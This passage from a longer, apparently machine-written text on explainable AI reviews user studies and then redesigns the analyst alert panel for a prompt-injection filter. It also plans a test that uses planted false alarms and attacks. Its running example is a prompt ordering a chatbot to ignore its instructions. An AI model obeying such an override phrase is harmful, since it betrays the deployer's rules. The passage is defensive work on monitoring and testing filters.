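People hadn't simply learned to answer "cannot tell" every time, because that would have lowered their scores on the four questions that the explanation could answer. The full Navigator raised those scores too, by about 13 points for both kinds of explanation. (For SHAP, the published accuracy over all ten questions is four to five points higher in two of the groups than these parts imply. The discrepancy is too small to change the conclusion.)

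The first group finished the study in 10.1 minutes on average, compared with 15.7 for participants whose chatbot only stated limits and 16.2 for those with the full Navigator. Six extra minutes is a short time for a lesson that people can use afterwards without the chatbot, but far too long to spend on every alert. Stating only the limits also made people rate the SHAP chart as less detailed, while the full Navigator did not.

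The trial tested whether people understood explanations, not whether they caught a model's errors. An analyst may know what a SHAP chart can't show and still accept a false alert. Most participants knew little about AI. They took the test right after using the chatbot, so what they learned may fade. No group got a second explanation without also being told the first one's limits.

That would have been a test of an earlier proposal. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, suggested showing people two explanations that make up for each other's gaps. The second should add something new, or a broader or more detailed view, without repeating much of the first. But the two must share enough for people to connect them. The proposal expresses this as

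information gained = information in the second explanation − overlap with the first.

A SHAP chart and a counterfactual for the same case work well together because the chart shows what contributed to the score and the counterfactual shows what would change it. A counterfactual pairs less well with a set of decision rules, because the two overlap too much, or with a ranking of features for the whole model, because the two have too little in common.

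The proposal included no user test, and in the later interviews, seeing three explanations together did not reliably correct people's misreadings. The Navigator also gives people a second explanation, but first tells them why the current one can't answer their question. According to the 2025 proposal, listing every limit would overwhelm people, so a panel should state only the limit that matters most for the decision.

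### Redesigning the alert panel

The support team's open alert concerns a prompt that orders the chatbot to ignore its instructions and comes from an account created that day. Suppose the current panel shows the score of 0.70, SHAP bars of 0.35 and 0.25, an attention heat map, and the sentence "Flagged because the prompt shows signs of malicious intent."

The designer should first remove the sentence, because it fits every alert, and can then put the prompt and the account's history at the top. The panel should take this history directly from the customer database, so that an analyst can notice if the filter has received the wrong account age.

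For one in five alerts, chosen at random, the panel could hide everything else until the analyst has chosen "attack", "harmless" or "not sure". This would take the whole team only about five minutes a day. It would also give the team the initial answers it needs to measure whether analysts give up correct judgements after seeing the filter's output.

Next, the panel shows an audited rate instead of the score, such as "Of 100 alerts checked last week, 32 were attacks." With enough audited cases, it can give the rate for similar alerts, such as those on Portuguese prompts. The score can stay only if the team has checked its calibration.

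The panel replaces the SHAP bars with two results from rescoring the prompt. The filter would not have raised an alert if the prompt had lacked the order to disregard instructions, nor would it have raised one if the account had been old. These results answer the question that analysts would probably have tried to answer with the bars. Below them, the panel lists evidence for and against an attack, with sources. The designer should keep both headings even when one is empty, so that analysts can see that the search found no such evidence.

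Finally, the analyst chooses to block the user, let the prompt through or escalate. If the company has agreed that missing an attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the panel can also show the message "Dismiss the alert only if you think the chance of an attack is below 1 in 11."

The other displays move to a separate view for the builder or another specialist, who has the time to test what they suggest:

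| Display | Who sees it | Wording of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Audited rate | Analyst | "This rate comes from last week's alerts. It may change if attackers change their methods." |
| Results of rescoring | Analyst | "This shows what triggers the filter, not whether the user is an attacker." |
| Evidence for and against | Analyst | "This list may be incomplete. Read the whole prompt before you dismiss the alert." |
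| SHAP and LIME bars | Specialist | "These bars do not show what would happen if you removed a feature." |
| Drift charts | Specialist | "A change here does not mean that the filter makes more errors." |
| Attention maps | Specialist | "A high weight does not show that a word caused the decision." |
| Head scores | Specialist | "These scores do not show what a head's job is or whether the alert is correct." |

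The head-level chart should show positive and negative scores separately, next to the results of removing the same heads and of removing random heads. Analysts would lose little without it, since no one has shown that such a chart helps people judge a single alert. They should still be able to send a case to the specialist with one click.

### A check before deployment

The team should test the new panel on old prompts with known answers before relying on it. False alarms are easy to find, because two in three alerts are false. Missed attacks are much rarer. Auditing 100 unflagged prompts a day would find only about 13 in a working year, so the builder would have to write new attacks and keep the ones the filter lets through.

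*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) shows a useful way to plant errors. The researchers gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for writing tasks. One plan had a wrong step, another was missing a step, a third had irrelevant steps, and the rest had no planted errors. Participants assessed each draft before and after the forcing questions and rated their workload.

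The support team could similarly plant a false alarm on a Portuguese question, a missed attack, and an alert in which the filter received an account age of zero. For each one, the panel should show what it would show in real use. If the designer makes the faults easier to see than they would be at work, the test will overstate how well the panel helps the team spot errors.

Each analyst should work with three versions of the display: the verdict alone, the verdict with the empty sentence about malicious intent, and the new panel. The empty sentence, a placebic explanation, serves as a control. If analysts catch no more errors with the new panel than with the empty sentence, the panel's content isn't helping. No analyst should judge the same prompt twice, and every prompt should appear in all three versions for different analysts, so that no version gets easier cases.

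The team should count the false alarms that analysts accept, the attacks they dismiss and the time they take. It should also ask what they conclude from the panel, with "cannot tell from this display" as a possible answer, as Xuan and colleagues recommend. Examples are:

- "Would this prompt have raised an alert if it came from an old account?" The panel shows that it would not.
- "Which feature matters most to the filter across all prompts?" The analyst cannot tell.
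- "Are people with new accounts more likely to be attackers?" Again, the analyst cannot tell.

The test needs enough cases in which the filter is wrong. Participants in the 2021 meal experiment saw only three wrong suggestions per condition, and those in the fact-checking study saw four in all. Suppose one analyst catches 30% of the filter's errors in the long run and another catches 60%. If each sees three errors, their results will vary like this:

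| Errors caught, of 3 | Analyst who catches 30% | Analyst who catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 6% |
| 1 | 44% | 29% |
| 2 | 19% | 43% |
| 3 | 3% | 22% |

The better analyst will fail to score higher than the other about 35% of the time, but only about 3% of the time with 20 errors each.

Large experiments can average out much of this noise. Buçinca and colleagues had 663 decisions on wrong advice, so their group averages are fairly reliable even though each person's score is not. But if a small team of eight analysts each see three errors per version, and catch about 30% of them with either version, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 26 percentage points between the two versions. With 20 errors each per version, the margin falls to about 10 points. The real margins are somewhat wider because some prompts are harder than others and analysts differ in skill.

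With 20 wrong and 20 right verdicts for each of the three versions, every analyst would judge 120 prompts. At 90 seconds each, that takes three hours, which the team could spread over a week. The team should decide in advance how many attacks analysts may wrongly dismiss before it rejects the panel, regardless of how many false alarms they catch. It should also repeat at least part of the test when the builder retrains the filter, because the retrained filter will make different mistakes.
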